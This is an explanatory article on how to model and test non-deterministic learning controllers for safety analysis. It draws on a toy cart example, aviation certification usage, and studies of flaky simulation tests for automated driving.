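# Modelling the non-deterministic behaviour of learning control systems for safety analysis

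## What does it mean to call a learning controller non-deterministic?

A learning control system operates a machine using rules learned at least partly from data. Safety analysis aims to show in advance that the machine will stay out of dangerous states, or enter them only very rarely. According to *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), conventional safety assurance rests on the premise that people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins. By 2016, controllers that adapt while they work were in use in industrial plants and missile guidance, though not in civil aviation. Such controllers put that premise in doubt, and engineers and regulators often express the doubt by calling them "non-deterministic". The word covers several properties, and a method that deals with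 one may do nothing about another.

### Controller, plant and closed loop

The *controller* reads measurements and issues commands. The *plant* is the physical thing that responds to them, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby from the research institute SRI International, describes the classical arrangement. The controller compares the plant's desired state, given as an input, with its actual state, given by an observed output. From the difference and its history, the controller computes a command meant to bring the difference to zero. The command changes the plant, and the resulting measurements lead to the next command, so the controller and plant form a *closed loop*.

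A cart on a straight track is about the smallest closed loop that shows the problem. Let x be its distance from the centre of the track, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each time step the controller issues a command u, and an outside push w (a gust, a bump in the rail) moves the cart as well:

x_next = x + u + w, with w anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1.

Any position more than 2 from the centre is unsafe. The controller is a small trained network that computes u = −0.5x, which moves the cart halfway back to the centre at each step, so the next position is x_next = 0.5x + w.

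Suppose the cart starts at x = 1. Without pushes it passes through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A push of 0.1 to the right at every step gives 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the same push to the left gives 1, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05. All three runs use the same controller. The series of states that the closed loop passes through in one run is called a *trajectory*.

A *safety property* is a statement about trajectories. It can be absolute (the cart never goes more than 2 from the centre) or allow for a small risk (the probability that the cart goes further than that within a thousand steps is at most one in a million). Either kind of claim applies only within an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to be used and for which its makers claim safety. For the cart, the domain includes the limit of 0.1 on the pushes. A push of 3 would throw the cart out of bounds at once, but this would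 not make the claim false, because the claim does not cover pushes that large. Finding out whether the pushes on a real track stay within the limit requires studying the track rather than the controller.

Defining the domain of a learned component is itself a research problem. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) proposes a procedure for this and applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting domain was more detailed than those others had defined for the same use.

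### What the network computes

A neural network consists of simple units that each multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the products, and pass the sum through another function, usually one whose graph is not a straight line. In many current networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights, typically in many small steps that each reduce the gap between the network's output and the desired output on a set of examples.

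The cart's network has two ReLU units. One receives x and the other receives −x, and the output combines them:

u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

At x = 1 the units give 1 and 0, so the command is −0.5. At x = −1 they give 0 and 1, so the command is +0.5. The result is a straight line, which an engineer could have written down without training a network. A practical network may have thousands or millions of units. If they are ReLUs, the graph of its commands is made of many flat pieces joined along creases, and nobody can tell from the weights where the pieces are steep.

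In a *feedforward* network, signals never return to a unit they have passed, so the output depends only on the current inputs, as Wilkinson and colleagues note. In a feedback network, the output also depends on earlier states, but the same initial memory and sequence of inputs still produce the same outputs. A *frozen model*, whose parameters no longer change once it is in service, is therefore usually a fixed function.

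Some controllers, however, compute a probability for each possible command and then draw one at random. This is common in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which can alter the last digits of a result. A trained network does not have to vary from run to run, and how much a real system does vary has to be measured.

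### Four properties under one word

Most people who call a controller non-deterministic mean that it behaves randomly. The FAA study's glossary defines a nondeterministic system as one in which random processes influence future states, so the same initial inputs may lead to a different state on each run. A more exact word is *stochastic*, which means that several next states are possible and each has a probability. A controller that draws its commands at random is stochastic. So is the cart's closed loop if a coin toss decides between a push of 0.1 to the left and one to the right, even though the network inside the loop remains a fixed function.

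Computer scientists who prove properties of programs use "non-deterministic" more narrowly, to mean that several next states are possible and no probabilities are assigned to them. The statement that w lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is non-deterministic in this sense. From x = 1 it permits every next position from 0.4 to 0.6, without implying that they are equally likely. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from the analysis of controllers that run on a periodic schedule, in which the model leaves the controller's start time open. A real controller starts at a definite time, but a proof that covers every permitted start time also covers the actual one. Here the non-determinism is part of the model, and the analyst may have introduced it on purpose.

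Ignorance of a fixed quantity, or *epistemic uncertainty*, is different again. Suppose the cart's motor multiplies every command by a constant k, which nobody has measured but which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. From x = 1, without pushes, the next position is 1 − 0.5k, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the same range that the pushes produce. The difference appears over more steps. With k = 0.8 the cart moves through 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216 and continues towards the centre, as it would for any k in the range, whereas a steady push of 0.1 (with k = 1) keeps it near 0.2. Experiments can also determine k, but no amount of data will stop the gusts. An analyst who treats an unknown constant as something that varies at every step may therefore be much too pessimistic, but treating a real disturbance as a constant is the dangerous error.

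What remains is plain unpredictability, which needs neither chance nor missing parameters. Suppose that training had given the same two units other weights, and a constant term besides:

u = 1 − 3 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Without pushes, the cart now follows x_next = 1 − 2|x|, a tent map and a textbook example of chaos. If one cart starts at 0.3 and another at 0.301, each step doubles the gap between them as long as both are on the same side of the centre. After eight steps they are on opposite sides, and after ten they are at −0.2 and −0.776. Readings from a sensor that cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.301 are therefore no use for forecasting the tenth position, even though each position follows exactly from the one before.

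This badly behaved cart is nevertheless safe in still air, since a start between −1 and 1 keeps it between −1 and 1 for ever. Predicting where a system will be and showing where it will never be are separate tasks, and it is the latter that safety analysis needs. (The margin is thin, however. With the pushes restored, the cart can go from the centre to 1.1, −1.3, −1.7 and then −2.5, which is unsafe.)

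A fixed function can be difficult to verify even if it is not chaotic, as in a case that Wilkinson and colleagues retell. Aircraft fuel tanks have awkward shapes, so engineers usually convert sensor signals into a fuel level with a very large lookup table, filled in from a detailed simulation. Two engineering firms, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained a feedforward network on data from the same kind of simulation, checked it against separate data, and then fixed its weights. The network agreed well with both data sets, but this did not show what it would output between the test points, so the engineers had to devise a mathematical argument that its curve was bounded and well behaved there.

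The FAA study lists a similar general hazard for fixed networks, an unsafe response in a region of inputs that verification never covered. The same input would trigger the fault every time, but a pilot who met it once, in conditions that looked ordinary, could not tell it from a random failure.

### How aviation documents use the word

The FAA study shows how hard it is to give "deterministic" a fixed meaning. Its objectives contrast "adaptive" systems with "deterministic" ones. It then defines a deterministic system as one whose future states develop without randomness, so that the same input from the same initial state always produces the same output. Hardly any physical system meets this definition, because electronics and sensors are noisy, so the study relaxes it to allow systems in which the noise causes no appreciable variation in observed behaviour. For instance, a program that runs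 as several parallel threads may access shared memory in a different order each time, but it can still count as deterministic if its designers have dealt properly with the effects of that ordering. The important requirement is probably that the whole computation finishes before its deadline.

After this concession, the term described how much variation an observer is prepared to overlook rather than a mechanism. The authors found that an adaptive system might fall on either side, depending on where and how it uses feedback, and they dropped both "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" from the rest of the study as too "complex". They asked instead whether people can sufficiently understand, predict and verify the effects of adaptation. That seems the better question, though the answer has no official standing, because the authors worked for NASA and the manufacturer Honeywell, and the document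 states that it is not FAA policy. Neidhoefer (2007), in *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System*, had earlier tried to keep the term usable by dividing it into "ideal" and "functional" determinism, and argued that autonomous aircraft should have the property.

By contrast, EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, announced its working group on artificial intelligence in June 2019 by writing that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" (EUROCAE, *New working group*). The phrase is still on the group's own page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*), in a statement of purpose that doesn't define it. The claim is false if it means that all AI software involves randomness, since the fuel network is a counterexample, but it is reasonable if it means that people cannot readily foresee what a trained network will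 do with unfamiliar inputs.

People may also call a learning controller non-deterministic because they use the word loosely. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, gives the usual definition of a deterministic program (a specific input always generates the same output) but adds that people sometimes use "deterministic" to mean conventional, logic-based software. In that sense, a "non-deterministic" program is one that nobody wrote out by hand. The same outlet reports that the first version of the standard WG-114 is working on, still a draft, will allow only frozen models trained by *supervised learning*, that is, from examples that pair each input with the desired output. These models are the most likely to give the same output for the same input.

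### Frozen, retrained and still learning

Specifying when the learning happens clears up much of the confusion. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which adapts in its operating environment. It avoids the common terms "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. *Online learning* means that the controller's parameters change during operation, whether or not it is connected to the internet.

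When a model is frozen, analysts have one function to study. The roadmap, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, says that the safety of such a model can be assured during design and validation. Someone still has to establish that the model is frozen, so the 2016 study asks developers to show that they have disabled the means of updating it.

Many systems fall between the two FAA categories. Their makers collect data from service, retrain the model, and release a new frozen version. Each version is a fixed function, but the function can change from one version to the next. If retraining turned the cart's rule into u = −0.6x, the cart would move from 1 to 0.4 in still air instead of to 0.5, and every earlier test would be evidence about a controller that is no longer on the cart. Training also commonly starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical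 data can produce different networks, although this randomness ends before the cart moves.

Online learning changes the controller's function during the run. Let the cart's command be u = −gx, where an adaptation rule adjusts the gain g after each step. The gain may be 0.5 early in the day and 0.8 after an hour of wind. At x = 1, the controller then issues −0.5 at first and −0.8 later. An observer who records x and u but not g sees two outputs for the same input and may well conclude that the controller is random. If the observer also records g, the loop can again be described by a fixed rule, whose state is the two numbers x and g.

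Jacklin and Rushby seem to disagree about whether adaptive controllers are deterministic. Jacklin's *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, has a page titled "Most Controllers Are Deterministic" and places the non-determinism in the environment from which the controller learns. Jacklin thought it reasonable to require that an adaptive controller behave predictably when it starts from the same initial conditions and receives the same history of inputs. Rushby objected that adaptive control is not the "deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm" that certification expects.

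The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Jacklin's point concerns the adaptation rule together with everything it stores, while Rushby's applies most strongly to the mapping from measurement to command, which is not fixed. The practical difficulty is that the controller's behaviour depends on its history. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that an adaptive system's performance is predictable only to someone who knows what it has learned so far, and nobody knows that before a flight. Jacklin himself raised the difficult case of a controller that has to restart in the air. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile.

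### What stands for each uncertainty in a calculation

An analyst has to represent each of these uncertainties mathematically. A set lists the possibilities, and a probability distribution also gives the likelihood of each. A set of distributions is used when outcomes are random but the analyst knows their probabilities only within limits, as when a few weeks of wind records show that a push to the right is neither very rare nor very common. The last column of the table below gives the cart's next position from x = 1, under the rule u = −0.5x except in the bottom row.

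| Kind of uncertainty | Mathematical object | Next position from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes, no probabilities | Set | Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Randomness with known probabilities | Probability distribution | 0.4 or 0.6, each with probability ½ |
| Randomness with partly known probabilities | Set of distributions | 0.6 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.7, otherwise 0.4 |
| Ignorance of a fixed quantity | Set of candidate values, or a distribution that expresses degrees of belief | 1 − 0.5k in still air, for a single unknown k between 0.8 and 1.2 |
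| Unpredictability of a fixed rule | The rule itself, applied to a set of possible starting states | Tent map in still air, with a sensor accurate to 0.01: from −1.02 to −0.98 |

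## Why do repeated tests of a learning controller disagree, and what does a pass prove?

To test a closed loop, an engineer puts it in a chosen starting situation, lets it run, and checks the trajectory against a safety property. The test is *repeatable* if a second run gives the same result. A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody deliberately changed anything. Software engineers have long known about flaky tests in ordinary programs, and researchers have more recently begun to count them in tests of automated driving. The learned network is one of several causes of flakiness, and often a minor one.

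### Variation inside the controller

Training is the earliest source of variation. The random starting weights and order of the examples normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. Two networks trained with different seeds can agree closely on the training examples but differ on inputs in between, where no example constrains them.

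Fixing the seed does not remove all of this variation, because some of it comes from computer arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The same operations in the same order produce the same rounding error every time, so Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, call it a misconception that rounding itself causes run-to-run variation. Results vary only when something changes the order, such as a different compiler setting, several threads running at once, or a move from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU), which computes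 many partial sums in parallel.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, so they are exposed to this effect. Their outputs can even depend on the *batch size*, the number of inputs a GPU handles together, because the software may split the same sum differently for different batch sizes. A robot that sends camera images to a shared server could therefore receive slightly different commands for the same image, depending on how many other robots were using the server.

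Whether such a difference matters depends on the closed loop. The two sums above differ by 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. Under the cart's rule u = −0.5x, each step halves a difference in position, so this one disappears. Under the chaotic rule, fifty doublings would increase it to one eighth of a unit. If a controller picks the highest-scoring of several manoeuvres, a change in the last digit can also change which one it picks when the top scores are nearly tied.

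Other controllers vary by design. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. A *vision-language-action* model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands, and some of these models draw each part of the command at random. This randomness can be large compared with rounding. Suppose the cart's controller outputs −0.5x plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. After one step from x = 1, the positions scatter around 0.5 with the same standard deviation. Each later step halves the existing scatter and adds a new random amount, so the standard deviation levels off at about 0.058.

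Controllers that are not neural networks can also give different results when a test is repeated. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied an industrial program that assigns elevators to passengers' calls. The program uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly recombines and randomly alters candidate solutions. The same day of passenger traffic could produce different assignments on different runs, even though the building simulator was deterministic.

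### Timing, messages and sensors

Software for robots and driverless cars usually consists of separate modules that run at the same time and exchange messages. One module might locate the vehicle while another plans its path. The planner uses the latest message of each kind that it has received. If the position message arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous run, the planner uses an older position and may choose a different path. At 15 metres per second, a braking command that comes 0.05 seconds late makes the car start braking 75 centimetres further along.

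Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, measured the effect in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They found that Apollo's planning module is itself deterministic. They then reran 6,158 simulated scenarios from eight automatic test generators nine times each. In the initial run, 658 of the scenarios had ended in a collision. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of those collisions, and only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. The planned paths varied far more than whether a scenario ended in a collision. On average, a rerun exactly reproduced only 1,116 of the 231,463 plans from the initial runs, less than half a percent.

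In one of their scenarios, a car driven by Apollo has to get round a stationary vehicle while another car waits at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs with the same software version and the same scenario, Apollo stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it drew up alongside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit it.

Sensors also add noise. If the cart's position sensor is wrong by up to 0.01, the command −0.5x is wrong by up to 0.005, which this loop easily tolerates. A controller whose commands change sharply near that position could react quite differently. In a simulator, engineers often add sensor noise on purpose. For example, a virtual laser scanner may drop some of its weakest returns. Engineers can reproduce this simulated noise with a seed, but they can't reproduce the noise from real sensors on the road.

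### How much the simulator varies

Most published measurements come from simulators, because nobody can stage the same near-collision a thousand times on a real road. Many of these simulators run on game engines, the software that computes motion and images for video games. To keep motion smooth, an engine may use the time it took to draw the last image as the time step for the next physics calculation. A slower or busier computer then calculates the same movement in coarser steps. The engine may also split its work across several processor cores, which finish in no fixed order.

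Chance and colleagues repeatedly ran the same scenarios with cars and pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine, and recorded their positions. These deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres, while the researchers considered only 1 centimetre tolerable. CARLA stayed within that tolerance only when they kept the computer's load at 75% or less and stopped each run at the first vehicle collision.

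A deviation in position need not change a test's result, so Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn compared the results directly in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025). They split the 25 routes of a popular CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a driving network with frozen weights. For each run they counted violations of eight requirements, such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. They classed a scenario as potentially flaky if any count differed between runs, and 40 scenarios (31.3%) were. At one four-way stop, the car crossed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second, collided with that car in a third, and in a fourth got stuck before hitting both the other car and a motorcyclist.

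The definition also includes scenarios where the driving hardly varied. In the scenario with the most different results, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier on every run, but CARLA's collision sensor reported between zero and five collisions. The share of scenarios that have violations in some runs but not others may therefore be lower than 31.3%. Still, collisions with other vehicles were the most variable count, with a mean standard deviation of 0.3 across the forty scenarios.

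*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up by the same team (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin), used a newer CARLA release and a different benchmark of 220 short routes. This time 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. Because the benchmark changed, we can't tell whether the simulator had become worse. The study also compares two runs of each scenario step by step to find when they first differ. All 220 pairs diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor readings. The team concludes that the way CARLA sets up a scenario is the main cause. Small differences at the start then grow as the cars react to one another.

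In the same study, the similarity of two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds, but this figure exaggerates how much they differed. The measure multiplies together the similarities of all readings and commands so far, and at 20 steps per second there are 480 of these after 12 seconds. An average similarity of 99.5% for each gives a product of about 9%. The runs differed from the start, but 124 of the 220 scenarios still gave the same violation counts in all ten runs.

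Simulation does not always produce this much flakiness. The same researchers tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a small driving network. In the first study, all 200 scenarios gave identical results once the researchers had made sure that the environment was properly reset before each one. In the second, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. In a separate comparison of 1,500 MetaDrive scenarios, 71 differed in some way between runs. In 9 of these, the driving network diverged first, choosing a different action after identical readings.

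Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared five combinations of simulator, driving system and type of test, and again ran each test ten times. They gave every run a score f for each requirement, such as the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles. A test's *soft flakiness* is the spread of its scores,

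max(f₁, …, f₁₀) − min(f₁, …, f₁₀),

and the test is *hard flaky* if at least one score lies above the pass/fail threshold and at least one lies on or below it. For 12 of the 17 combinations of set-up and score, the most variable test covered the score's entire range.

| Simulator and driving system | Tests, ten runs each | Share with varying results | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, classical feedback controller | 1,000 | 4% to 16% | Amini and colleagues |
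| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules, some of them networks) | 1,000 | 0% to 6% | Amini and colleagues |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network from sensors to commands) | 100 | 0% to 40% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22% to 74% | Amini and colleagues |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% | Amini and colleagues |
| CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31.3% | Osikowicz and colleagues, first study |
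| CARLA (newer release), TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% | Osikowicz and colleagues, follow-up |
| MetaDrive, small network | 200 | 0% | Osikowicz and colleagues, first study |
| MetaDrive, small network | 1,000 | 0.3% | Osikowicz and colleagues, follow-up |

The ranges in the upper rows cover different requirements, and those rows count only tests that switched between pass and fail, so they are not strictly comparable with the lower ones. Still, two patterns are fairly clear. A classical controller without a neural network was also flaky, which confirms that much of the variation comes from outside the controller. The built-in BeamNG driver went from very flaky to almost perfectly repeatable when its test contained only an empty road, with no other traffic for small differences to affect.

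Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which describes a tool called SDC-Scissor, reports that between 1% and 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on how failure was defined, and that the researchers discarded them from their dataset. This is understandable for a tool that learns to predict test results, since a label that changes from run to run makes a poor training example. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that flaky tests can also halt the automated process that builds and releases software, even when the fault lies in the test code and not in the driving system.

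For safety analysis, however, discarding flaky tests seems to be a mistake, because a test that sometimes ends in a plausible collision is what the analyst is looking for. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of forty flaky tests, with ten runs of each. The simulator produced something physically impossible in only one test, where the streets disappeared and left the car without ground beneath it. In eleven, the car or its neighbours became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. The remaining twenty-eight showed ordinary driving with different outcomes, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

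### From this run to the next

A pass shows that the controller met the test's criteria in one run. To use it as evidence of safety, a tester has to assume that the next run will have the same result, that similar situations will too, and that the system will behave in service as it did on the test bench. These assumptions hold well enough for much conventional software that certification standards such as DO-178C accept tests as evidence, but with a learning controller each can fail independently of the others.

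The first assumption fails whenever the result varies and the tester has not seen enough runs to notice. Suppose the true chance of a collision in Apollo's encounter with the waiting car is one in five, as the 20 runs suggest. A single test then passes 80% of the time, three tests all pass with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, and ten all pass with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the chance of a collision is one in a hundred, ten tests all pass about 90% of the time, although that risk would be intolerable on the road.

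The same arithmetic applies to the studies above. A scenario that gave one result in ten runs may still have a second, rarer result, so the shares in the table are best read as lower bounds. Amini and colleagues tested directly what the extra runs are worth. They generated 1,000 random tests and ran each once, then generated another 1,000 and ran each ten times, counting a test as a failure if any run failed. For Pylot's distance from other vehicles they found 19 failing tests with single runs and 66 with ten. For lane-keeping by the BeamNG driver the figures were 240 and 669. (Their most extreme contrast, none against 645 for the classical controller's distance from other vehicles, is hard to accept. If 645 of 1,000 tests fail at least once in ten runs, single runs of such tests should produce some 65 failures or more.)

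The time each run takes limits how often a tester can repeat a test. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average. Running 1,000 such scenarios ten times each would take one computer about 90 days. Amini and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's scores would vary. In three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is best) between 82% and 96%. Such predictions can save testers from rerunning stable tests, but they don't show how often an unstable test fails. How many random runs are needed to put a limit on that failure rate is a separate statistical question.

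The calculation with 0.8¹⁰ also assumes that test runs are independent and that they sample the conditions of later use. Ten consecutive runs on a lightly loaded computer may meet neither assumption. Chance and colleagues found CARLA precise enough for their purposes at a load of 75% but not above it, so a hundred matching results at low load would not have shown how much results vary above 75%.

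### From the tested point to its neighbours

Suppose now that the result of each test never varies. The cart's network follows u = −0.5x as before, except that training has left a fault in it:

u = +1.5 if x lies between 0.731 and 0.732, and u = −0.5x everywhere else.

(A ReLU network's output cannot jump, but four more units can produce a spike like this with very steep sides.) If the cart starts at x = 0.7315 in still air, the faulty command sends it to 2.2315, past the limit of 2.

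Suppose a tester runs 21 tests, starting the cart at every 0.1 from −1 to 1. None of these starts lies in the faulty interval. Each step halves the cart's distance from the centre, so after the first step the cart is always within 0.5 of the centre and cannot enter the interval. All 21 tests pass. Repeating them a thousand times gives the same passes and identical trajectories, so the results are perfectly repeatable.

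If a user is equally likely to start the cart anywhere between −1 and 1, they will hit the fault with probability 0.001/2, or once in 2,000 runs. If 2,000 carts go into service, about one will probably run off on its first start.

Turning on the gusts doesn't expose the fault. From any of the 21 starts, a push of up to 0.1 takes the cart at most 0.6 from the centre, and after that it stays closer. Even if the tester repeated the tests a million times in varying wind, the cart would never enter the interval where the fault lies. The trajectories would differ, though, and the tester might take their variety as a sign of thorough testing.

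Choosing the 21 starts at random would make it possible to hit the fault, but the chance would be only about 1%. With starts every 0.001, at least one would be certain to hit it, and this would take only 2,001 starts, but the tester does not know the fault's width in advance. The grid is also this small only because the cart has one input. With ten inputs, each divided into 2,000 steps, it would have about 10³³ points, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs.

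Engineers have always tested at separate points and drawn conclusions about what lies between them. This is justified only if they know the rule that produces the results. If they know the rule is the single straight line u = −0.5x, then correct results at 0.7 and 0.8 imply that the result at 0.75 is correct too. With a trained network, engineers lack this knowledge unless they get it another way, as the engineers of the fuel-level network did with their mathematical argument.

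### From the tested system to the one in service

Even a complete test of the cart would cover only one particular network, sensor and motor. Suppose the position sensor in a delivered cart reads 0.0315 too high. When this cart stands at 0.7, its controller receives 0.7315 and commands +1.5, and the cart moves to 2.2. The start at 0.7 therefore fails on every repetition in this cart, although it passed on every repetition on the test bench with identical software.

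The software may differ too. Retraining with another seed may remove the spike or move it somewhere else. A new compiler version or another type of GPU can change the order of additions. Chance and colleagues claim repeatable floating-point results only for the same program, hardware, configuration and order of execution. A controller that keeps learning after delivery becomes different from the tested version even if nobody modifies it.

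When the tests take place in simulation, the plant is also a model, and the result can depend on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. They then examined failures found by automatic search in three lane-keeping systems. When the search used a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search evaluated each road in two simulators at once.

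The authors call failures that recur in every simulator "valid", but the term is too strong because simulators can share a mistake. A failure that only one simulator reproduces may also be real, if that simulator happens to model the tyres best. The authors' result still shows that a verdict can depend on the simulator as much as on the controller. Better repeatability would not remove this dependence. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, the agreement of repeated runs with one another, from accuracy, their agreement with a reference such as the real road. A deterministic simulator has perfect precision but can still be wrong by the same amount every time.

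### What fixed seeds and deterministic runs are good for

Repeatability is still useful. An engineer looking for the cause of a crash needs to reproduce it, preferably after each attempted repair. In *regression testing*, engineers rerun old tests after changing the software to check that the change has not broken anything. If the old version always gave the same trajectory, any new trajectory must come from the change, but if the old version's trajectory varied between runs, engineers cannot tell from one run whether the change or chance is responsible.

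Huai and colleagues' method records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a simulation, works out which ones were available to the planner at each moment, and feeds these to the planner again in the same order. The replay reproduced 97% of the original plans exactly. It reproduced the faulty plan every time for all 658 collisions, and took 44% to 78% less time to reproduce a failure than rerunning the scenarios did. However, the replay is not closed-loop, so the planner's output doesn't change its later inputs. If a repaired planner brakes earlier, the recorded cars still move as they did in the original run, so the replay can confirm that the old mistake is gone but not that the new behaviour leads to a safe outcome.

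When a failure can't be replayed exactly, a shorter test may help. *Delta debugging* cuts a failing test down to the part that causes the failure. A program splits the test into pieces, runs smaller combinations of them, and keeps any combination that still fails. It repeats this with finer pieces until removing any single element would make the failure disappear. For an elevator system, a day with thousands of passengers may shrink to the few calls just before the error. With flaky tests, each combination needs more than one run, because one that can still fail may pass by luck, and the program would then keep pieces it doesn't need.

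Valle and colleagues replaced the single run with repeated runs and a statistical comparison of the failures, and saved time by running the full comparison only when necessary. They tried this on the elevator program and on a small simulated wheeled robot with a neural-network controller. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They attribute this to shortening, which removes many stretches of a long test where chance can push the run off course before the failure occurs.

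A fixed seed is the simplest way to make a run repeatable, and Osikowicz and colleagues recommend explicit seeds wherever a simulator deliberately uses randomness. A seed does not control the order of threads and messages, which depends on the computer. That order can be fixed too, but doing so can have side effects. Chance and colleagues describe a debugging program, rr, that makes all processes take turns on one processor core. If the real vehicle spreads its work over eight cores, a test run this way examines an order of events that may never occur in service, and may exclude the order that leads to a crash.

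More fundamentally, a test with one seed shows only one behaviour from the range. Suppose seed 7 makes the first gust on the sound cart +0.03. From x = 1 the cart then moves to 0.53 in every repetition. A thousand runs with seed 7 therefore give no more information than one, although on the track the cart can still reach any position from 0.4 to 0.6. Using a different seed for each run samples the range, and each run remains repeatable if the tester records its seed.

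If a team testing the faulty cart draws 100 random starts once and reruns them every night, it has a 95% chance of missing the fault on the first night, in which case every later rerun will miss it too. If the team instead draws 100 fresh starts every night and stores the seeds, it will find the fault after about 20 nights on average and can replay it the next morning.

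## How can a range of behaviours be written down as a model?

A formal model describes every behaviour the analyst considers possible, so one calculation can cover them all. Fixing a random seed reproduces only one behaviour, and changing the seed samples a few more. The common kinds of model differ mainly in whether they contain probabilities and how precisely the analyst must know them.

### States, steps and probabilities

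The simplest kind is a *transition system*, which lists states and the permitted steps between them. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write it as

(S, A, →, I, AP, L).

In a transition system, S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and I the set of states in which a run may begin. The relation → contains a triple (s, a, s′) for every permitted step from s to s′ under action a. AP is a set of basic statements, such as "the cart is more than 2 from the centre", and L records which of them are true in each state. A behaviour is any sequence of states that begins in I and follows →. A transition system defines which behaviours are possible, but not how likely they are.

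We can describe the cart this way with finitely many states by dividing the track between −2 and 2 into eight cells, each 0.5 wide, and adding one unsafe state for everything beyond. From the cell between 1.5 and 2, the rule x_next = 0.5x + w leads to positions between 0.65 and 1.1, so the model needs a step to the cell from 0.5 to 1 and another to the cell from 1 to 1.5. The other cells also have two successors each. No step leads to the unsafe state, so a cart that starts within 2 of the centre always stays there.

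The model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every real behaviour and some that cannot happen. For example, the cell from 0.5 to 1 has a step back to itself, so a cart in the model can stay there forever. The real cart leaves by its second step, because even with the strongest push to the right it goes from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. Extra behaviours don't matter if the model is still safe, but they can cause false alarms. The faulty cart, whose controller commands +1.5 between 0.731 and 0.732, gives a true alarm. Its cell from 0.5 to 1 also has a step to positions between 2.131 and 2.332, which 21 passing tests had not revealed.

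A *difference inclusion* keeps the exact position instead of a cell:

x_next ∈ F(x), which for the cart is x_next ∈ [0.5x − 0.1, 0.5x + 0.1].

Its counterpart in continuous time, the *differential inclusion* dx/dt ∈ F(x), limits the rate of change in the same way. Inclusions can express physical motion under bounded disturbances, again without probabilities. Because they have infinitely many states, an analyst cannot list the steps and has to compute a set that contains them.

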